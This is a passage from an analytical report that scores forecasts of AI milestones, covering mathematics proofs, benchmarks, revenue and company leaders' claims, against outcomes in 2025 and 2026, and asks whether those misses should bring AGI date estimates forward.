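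By this reckoning, three of the seven milestones arrived before their 2023 forecast dates, and none is late. But a late result was hardly possible, because none of the seven dates has clearly passed. Respondents were slow to revise their views on mathematics. In 2023 they forecast publishable theorems for 2045, 14 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had. If the proofs of 2026 count, that revision corrected less than half of the error in the 2016 forecast.

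### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2022 mathematicians had solved one. Researchers and experts then forecast when AI would solve another, in two questions that differ in three ways:

| | ESPAI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% by about 2050 (2023 survey) and about 2054 (December 2024 survey) | 60% by 2040 (2025) |
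| Which problems count | Long-standing unsolved problems "such as" a Millennium Prize problem | Only a Millennium Prize problem |
| What AI must do | Solve it | Solve it or "substantially assist" |
| What the date refers to | When a leading lab could do it within a year | When it happens |

Todd, who reports the 2054 date, describes the 2024 question in nearly the same terms as the 2023 one. ESPAI's question is easier than LEAP's in that a less famous problem could count, but LEAP's allows a mathematician to do much of the work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median expert answer of 60%.

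Both questions seemed far from settled in the summer of 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an employee had given the company's AI model Claude the "unreasonable challenge" of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but an unreleased research version made progress on a related problem.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function are the inputs for which it equals zero, and the hypothesis states that all the nontrivial ones lie on a single line. Claude's partial result in August raised the proven minimum share of these zeros that lie on the line.

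AI solved a different Millennium Prize problem first. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for moving fluids can fail. In such a failure, a smooth flow "blows up", so that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite and the equations stop making sense. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize version also requires any outside force on the fluid to be smooth, which rules out causing a breakdown with an artificially jagged push.

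Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that there were rumours about the origins of that proof and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute matters for scoring because, if the model had relied heavily on unpublished human work, the result would fit LEAP's "substantially assist" better than ESPAI's "solve".

In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros of the zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

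On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several Lean checkers had verified the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the same day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

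Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's contribution clearly meets LEAP's condition of substantial help. It is less clear that AI "solved" the problem in ESPAI's sense, so the Navier–Stokes result is a better match for that question. The choice barely affects the score, because both results came in 2026, about 28 years before the date forecast in the 2024 survey.

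The forecast was less wrong than a 28-year miss suggests, because respondents did not rule out an early solution. If the yearly chance were constant, their 50% by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by November 2026, and LEAP's 60% by 2040 would imply about 8%. People who expected AI to improve gradually would have given the first years a lower probability. But ESPAI's respondents disagreed so much that their average probability for those years may have been higher.

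Both groups had therefore probably given what happened a 4% to 10% chance. LEAP's experts did better. They gave "by 2040" a 60% probability, for a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

AI also reached the level of the best Putnam entrants 25 years earlier than forecast, so the error in mathematics is more than the single embarrassing miss that anyone could find by searching dozens of forecasts. Todd, whose forecasts were otherwise more bullish than most, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to get it right, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

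### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

Forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics once. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Experienced forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

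| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems for high-school students | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57% | 68% |
| Something-Something V2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70% | 67% |

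The best score on MATH was about 7% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach about 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva, a language model trained on scientific and mathematical text, almost reached that level three years early.

Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the results independent, two or more misses would have happened only about 5% of the time. The forecasters were overconfident, but not always too pessimistic. Video recognition improved about as much as they expected, and resistance to altered images improved more slowly. Both of their large errors were on tests of language models.

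### What happened to the XPT forecasts

The participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) should have had an advantage over Steinhardt's forecasters. They could change their answers until the end of October 2022, four months after Minerva's result. They still expected too little. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, four of which were about AI's abilities:

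| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. The superforecasters had put the chance of this at about one in 43, and the experts at about one in 12.

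For the three benchmarks, the percentages are presumably the chance each group gave of a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities for such results should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average of about 50%. Both groups' averages were far below that.

If the four results were independent, the chance of a calibrated forecaster giving them probabilities this low would be s⁴ / 24, where s is the sum of the four probabilities and is at most 1. The superforecasters' sum of 0.389 gives a chance of about 0.1%, and the experts' sum of 0.985 gives about 4%.

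But the four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all of them. If they always moved together, the four questions would amount to one. A calibrated forecaster would then see a result as surprising as the superforecasters' about one time in ten, and one as surprising as the experts' about one time in four. The results were actually somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated, so they are good evidence that superforecasters underestimated language models in 2022, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

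### Did the experts beat the superforecasters?

On all four AI questions, the experts gave a higher probability than the other group to what happened, on average two and a half times as high. However, if the two groups were equally good and the questions independent, one group would still come out ahead on all four about one time in eight. Because the questions are related, the chance of such a result is higher than that, and the evidence that the experts were better is weaker.

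Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants, with a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

The climate questions suggest why the superforecasters did worse on AI. Both groups expected too much progress there, but the superforecasters were closer:

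| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both fields, the superforecasters predicted less change than the experts. This made their forecasts more accurate where technology moved slowly and less accurate where it moved quickly. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or experts in every field may be more optimistic about its progress, which would produce the same scores. Four questions from one fast-moving field aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

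Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing experts over superforecasters or the reverse. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that they beat the trend formula.

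## How forecasts of progress in 2025 and 2026 turned out

Many recent forecasts of AI progress had deadlines only a year or two away, so some can already be scored. These forecasters also had an advantage over those of 2016 and 2022 because they had seen the first AI models trained to reason at length, the kind of model behind much of the progress that followed.

### The AI Digest survey

In the winter of 2024 to 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the 421 participants as fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040, which is much faster progress than researchers expected in the Expert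 Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

In the last column of the table, 100% means that the figure rose exactly as much as the median forecast implied.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise as a share of the forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
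| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Under 20% |

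The forecasts for the five benchmarks were good. On average, AI improved about 19% more than participants expected, with errors in both directions. The largest error was on Cybench, where some participants who explained their forecasts had judged the tasks to be hard without looking at the trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

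Participants forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high. They argued, correctly, that AI companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that scores did not end up closer to 90%. Flawed questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the many models Epoch AI has run have together solved 87% of the problems.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of its timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. FrontierMath is also an imperfect test of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI commissioned it and has access to all but 50 of the problems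 and solutions.

Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that models could give people with only basic training meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have earned.

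The revenue forecast had the largest error. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to about 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error. The rest arose because revenue actually grew to nearly five times its starting level in a year.

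People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Someone can also expect fast progress on benchmarks without expecting AGI soon. Ege Erdil, for example, thinks benchmarks are a poorer measure of progress towards AGI than Eli Lifland does.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

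The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began forecasting about half a year after the AI Digest survey, and its members' forecasts for mathematics and coding were less accurate. The table includes two forecasts that Todd reports, one on revenue and one on the use of AI at work.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
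| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July |
| Share of work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

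The expert forecasts were most clearly wrong on **FrontierMath**. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed that level more than three years early. Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel and forecast 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. The AI Digest participants had forecast that year-end score almost exactly, months before Todd joined the panel.

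**LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard)** consists of difficult programming problems. The experts' median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The experts had expected that level at the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

However, a reader pointed out under the institute's post that this set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% is five correct answers, 53% would be eight, and the experts' 14% is about two. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The experts predicted too little progress, but with so few problems, the percentages exaggerate how much AI had improved.

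The forecasts for the **80% time horizon** date from April and May 2026, when the best result was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. This exceeded the public's median forecast but not the medians of the experts and superforecasters, which still look too low for the end of the year. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend, but the 2025 trend was every four and a half months. Even at the slower rate, the time horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in May to nearly 7 hours by the end of December.

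Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025. He didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. He also had not fully taken in how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can look nearly impossible for a long time and then be solved quickly. Todd corrected for both mistakes by the end of 2025 and predicted a time horizon of 6 hours for the end of 2026.

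The forecast for **AI's share of work** looks too low for a different reason. LEAP's organisers had shown panelists an estimate by economists that AI assisted with 2% of US work hours in November 2024. The economists later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who started from 2% and forecast 4% for the end of 2025 expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the same revised series, the share rose by about 40%. In that case, forecasters overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the level was too low, so this is not good evidence that people expected too little change.

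The published medians are not enough to rank LEAP's groups by accuracy. The public expected less progress than experts and superforecasters, who mostly gave similar answers. When those two groups disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has published an accuracy report on its 2022 tournament, but there seems to be none for LEAP yet.

### How AI 2027's authors graded it

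*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, includes figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other quantities at specific dates. The group has compared these figures with events by estimating a pace of progress for each quantity. A pace of 100% means that progress is on the scenario's schedule, and 50% means that it is half as fast.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, so its value grew at about a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also has the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Other figures were on or ahead of schedule. For example, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion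 at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They combined the predictions within each category, such as compute, and then combined the categories. Taking all 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to group by category because seven of the 15 are about compute, which they consider less central to AI progress.

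The choice of starting point also matters. The estimate for how much AI speeds up AI research had a pace of only 17%. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. AI had probably been less helpful at the start than they had thought, so the later figure looked bad even if growth since then had been fairly fast.

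The time horizon has two possible scores for another reason. METR's results were on pace (104%) compared with a typical model run in which events move at the scenario's speed. But they were at only 66% of the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which figures they included and how they combined them. They had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been one of the scenario's worst misses, so part of the increase since February may come from the change in questions rather than from events speeding up.

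In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. A closely related figure had been among the worst-scoring in February. AI's effect on research has probably grown quickly, but the change also shows how uncertain the measurements are. In August, the same group had thought such a large effect very unlikely.

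Kokotajlo expected roughly this, a pace somewhat below 100%, since his median date was a year later than the scenario's. The authors also grade their own predictions, although they have published them and the results in a spreadsheet.

The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. In it, China brings its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, which Lifland and colleagues accept has not happened. Their largest error was overestimating public concern about AI, as the AI Digest participants also did. In the scenario, the leading company has improved its security enough to keep out major criminal groups. Lifland and colleagues doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against today's AI agents.

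An earlier essay by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has a similar record. He correctly predicted that text predictors would turn into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves, and then into agents. But he also expected a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that extending trend lines can predict AI's abilities but not political outcomes, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate.

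### What company leaders promised

Company leaders usually make their forecasts in interviews and essays, without resolution criteria. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent claims about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them, with one hit and four misses. The hit was a prediction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies:

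| Claim | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code in 2025 | Missed, if it means code everywhere | About a year late, if it means Anthropic's own code |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, if they had to change companies' output noticeably | Met, if it is enough that companies used them for real work |
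| Elon Musk, xAI: AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed | Missed |

The ledger counts all three as misses. The generous readings are this report's.

In March 2025, Amodei said his claim would come true within three to six months. Anthropic reported in a securities filing, covered by Infobae in October 2026, that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That was 18 months after the claim, although Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier. The figure doesn't measure how much of a programmer's job Claude does, because engineers still decide what to build and review the result.

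Altman's claim is harder to grade because agents joined the workforce gradually. By September 2025, Anthropic was earning more than $500 million a year from its coding agent, which means many companies were paying for it. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave their own scenario credit for predicting something similar, that AI would work more like an employee in 2025. Someone who expected an agent to do a whole job without supervision would call both predictions wrong.

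The same excuse doesn't apply to Musk's claim. AI was better than nearly everyone at some tasks in 2025, such as contest mathematics, but people were still better at many others.

Todd's rule is that what company leaders promise in six months will arrive in six to 18 months. Amodei's 90% forecast fits the upper end of that range if he meant his own company. Leaders have also been right when others were sceptical, as Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was about mathematics. But a list of the most prominent claims will include many bold ones, and three settled claims are too few to estimate how far off company leaders usually are.

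It is too early to judge their most important forecasts. According to the LEAP paper of November 2025, the leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. The ledger still lists as pending a prediction by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AGI would arrive in five to ten years.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions. Three are on track, two are open and two are too early to grade. The other, that openly released models would fade in importance, is wrong. The main claim, AGI by 2027, may remain disputed even after the date passes because people disagree about what counts as AGI.

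### Forecasters who grade themselves

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

The predictions made in 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. One hit correctly predicted that a Chinese company would top a major leaderboard, which happened on a test of web development. The eight partial hits and misses all predicted more than clearly happened. For example, no major retailer appears to have made more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents. Researchers used AI agents to make scientific discoveries, but there was no broad agreement that the discoveries were important.

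These forecasters mostly expected change too early, whereas Todd finds that almost everyone expected it too late in the same period, but the predictions differ in kind. The forecasters deliberately pick unusual events, and many of their 2025 predictions were about politics, shopping and entertainment. For predictions made up to 2024, they scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on both geopolitics and investment. Many of the events they got wrong happened later than predicted. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chips would become part of the US trade war with China within a year, but it took until about 2022.

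The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes the open prediction "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. The report's own rules require a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and this prediction has no threshold. If AGI has already arrived, as Jensen Huang believes, the prediction came true before 2027 began. Under LEAP's definition, it would require a system that beats top professionals in every office occupation. The prediction could therefore be graded right or wrong depending on the definition chosen.

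Sceptics can also get a high score by choosing safe questions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the AI critic Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. That is 94%, about twice the State of AI Report's rate. But predictions that something dramatic will not happen within a year are usually correct, so the two rates are weak evidence of who understands AI better. Marcus also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He had dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as fantasy, so his success rate depends on which of his statements count as predictions.

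Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, took more care over this. In January 2026 she made ten predictions, five of which she thought had about an 80% chance of coming true during the year and five about a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true. She scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

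| Area | 80% prediction | 20% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not met |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not met |
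| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game: probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: met | Write a paper worthy of a top journal: met in spirit |

Cotra concludes that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. By mid-August, with several months left, three of the first group and one of the second had come true or probably had, a count that is consistent with good calibration. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and about on schedule in organising and video. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to describe, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

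### Economic growth, radiologists and driverless cars

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". AI may have affected particular groups, though. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but studies from other countries give mixed results. Large economies usually change little in a year or two, so this forecast didn't require much insight into AI.

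The best-known failed forecast about jobs came in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

However, Hinton's forecast was about how well AI would read scans, and the ledger's test is about employment. Even if a program read scans better than radiologists do, they could still have plenty of work, such as advising other doctors and deciding what to do about unusual findings. The number of radiologists clearly shows that his advice was wrong, but it doesn't show whether he was wrong about AI's ability, which is what HLMI forecasts are about.

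Driverless cars arrived later than Elon Musk predicted. In April 2019, he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and it had none. The State of AI Report correctly predicted that no company's driverless cars would cover more than 15 million miles in 2019. According to the report, Waymo, the leader, covered 1.45 million. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several US cities but still provide a small share of rides.

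LEAP's experts expect that share to rise quickly, with a median forecast of 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He assumes that the share roughly doubles each year, which puts it at about 1% in 2026. If that is right, the share would have to grow about sevenfold in a year to reach the experts' forecast for 2027. Their forecast may turn out to be much too high, although they underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics.

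### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, and that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The evidence for this is strong in mathematics, coding and revenue, but weaker for AI progress as a whole, for three reasons.

**The choice of questions.** Todd scores himself on five LEAP forecasts, which cover FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon, the use of AI at work, and revenue. LEAP also asks about driverless taxis, electricity use and AI companionship, which depend on more than AI's technical ability. Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent,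 economic indicators. The AI Digest results only partly fit this pattern, because participants underestimated revenue most of all.

**The questions are not independent.** Models that reason at length raised scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, helped AI solve famous open problems, and made coding agents good enough to sell. Anyone who underestimated this advance would have predicted slower progress than occurred on all of these questions. Together, the misses are stronger evidence than a single miss, but much weaker than five independent ones.

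Todd's own results show why a few questions are weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. Three of the five outcomes fell within his stated ranges or seemed on course to, and progress on the other two was much faster than he forecast. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. The two misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, are even less surprising because they probably have the same cause.

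A forecast that underestimates progress can be proved wrong before its deadline, but one that overestimates it usually can't. By October 2026, AI had already beaten the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030. If their forecast that 20% of ride-hailing trips will be driverless in 2030 is too high, we won't know until then. A review that includes unfinished forecasts is therefore biased towards finding ones that underestimated progress. This makes the misses on mathematics and coding a larger share of the results, though it doesn't change their size.

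The underestimates came mainly from broader panels such as LEAP. The AI Digest participants were close on most benchmarks, and *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Both sets of forecasts came from people who follow AI closely and expected AGI early. The experts on the broader panels made their largest confirmed errors on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can grade automatically. AI companies can train a model on such problems by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder to do for tasks such as organizing a wedding or doing a radiologist's daily work.

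## Whether errors on milestones should change the date for AGI

In December 2024, AI researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. It took less than two. Many people conclude that forecasts for AGI are too late as well. Their argument has three premises:

1. Forecasters expected AI to reach milestones later than it did.
2. The same people, or people with the same habits, produce the dates for AGI.
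3. Those habits distort the AGI dates in the same direction and by a similar proportion.

If all three are true, AGI will arrive sooner than the forecasts say.

### Were forecasters too slow, and are they the same people?

Forecasters clearly underestimated AI revenue and progress in mathematics and coding, but they overestimated progress in folding laundry. Some groups did well. Participants in the AI Digest survey could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. According to Epoch AI, their ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for AI companies' revenue.

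Half of these participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so using their accuracy on benchmarks as a reason to adopt their AGI date would favour 2030 over 2035 to 2040. Within the group, though, accuracy had little to do with dates. If the two were unrelated, a gap in scores at least as large as the one between people who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later would still arise 39% of the time.

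Milestone dates and AGI dates are also only loosely linked in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The HLMI date moved much further between 2022 and 2023 than the task dates did, so correcting the task dates doesn't automatically correct the HLMI date.

Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already, as Todd had by the end of 2025. They can even overcorrect. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the AI Digest participants' median forecast for the FrontierMath test was about 30% below the eventual result. After the announcement, it was about 10% above it.

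The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave its AGI date in spring 2026, when its members could already see that AI had beaten some of their 2025 forecasts. Moving that date earlier because of the same results would count them twice, unless the panel underreacted to them. The panel's date doesn't reflect later results: a Millennium Prize problem was solved in September, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November.

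### How far the wait would have to shrink

One way to apply the argument is to divide the time a milestone actually took by the time forecasters expected, which gives a shrinking factor. If a milestone took six years instead of twelve, the factor is 50%.

AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey in October of that year, and the median date for HLMI was 2047, 24 years away. For HLMI to arrive in 2035, the wait would have to be 12 years, or 50% of the forecast. For 2040 it would have to be 17 years, or 71%. The same calculation works for LEAP:

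| Forecast | Median date | Expected wait | Factor needed for 2035 | Factor needed for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | 2047 | 24 years | 50% | 71% |
| LEAP 2026, AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 24 years | 38% | 58% |
| LEAP 2026, AGI, overall | About 2057 | 31 years | 29% | 45% |

In 2026, LEAP's experts, whose conditional date the Forecasting Research Institute reports, expected a 24-year wait, the same as AI researchers expected in 2023. For arrival in 2035, the LEAP experts' wait would have to shrink to 9 years, and the AI researchers' to 12.

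The next table applies the factors for some of the milestones in this report to both 24-year waits. All of these milestones come from the 2016 survey except the open mathematics problem, which comes from the 2024 survey.

| Milestone | Expected wait | Actual wait | Factor | 2047 becomes | 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous open problem in mathematics | 30 years | 2 years | 7% | 2025 | 2028 |
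| Putnam mathematics contest | 34 | 9 | 26% | 2029 | 2032 |
| Atari games | 9 | 4 | 44% | 2034 | 2037 |
| Simple Python code | 8 | 5 | 63% | 2038 | 2041 |
| High-school history essay | 10 | 7 | 70% | 2040 | 2043 |
| Speech in a noisy place | 8 | 6 | 75% | 2041 | 2044 |
| Translation | 8 | 7 | 88% | 2044 | 2047 |
| LEGO assembly | 8 | Over 10 | Over 125% | After 2053 | After 2056 |
| Folding laundry | 6 | Over 10 | Over 167% | After 2063 | After 2066 |

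The top row is already wrong for HLMI, which did not arrive in 2025. By December 2026, just over three of the 24 years had passed without HLMI, so its factor must be more than 13%.

For the ten milestones from 2016 that were due by the end of 2026, the median factor is 75%. Applying it would move the ESPAI date to 2041 and the LEAP date to 2044, both slightly after the 2035 to 2040 window. The three late milestones could end up with even higher factors, but the median would stay the same. With only ten milestones and factors ranging from 44% to well over 167%, this is a rough guide at best. Still, moving the ESPAI date to 2035 this way would require a factor of 50%, and only one of the ten milestones had a factor that low.

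The two smallest factors in the table come from milestones that respondents expected to be decades away. Distant milestones that will arrive on time can't be in the table yet, so these two factors don't show that longer-range forecasts overestimate the wait by a larger proportion.

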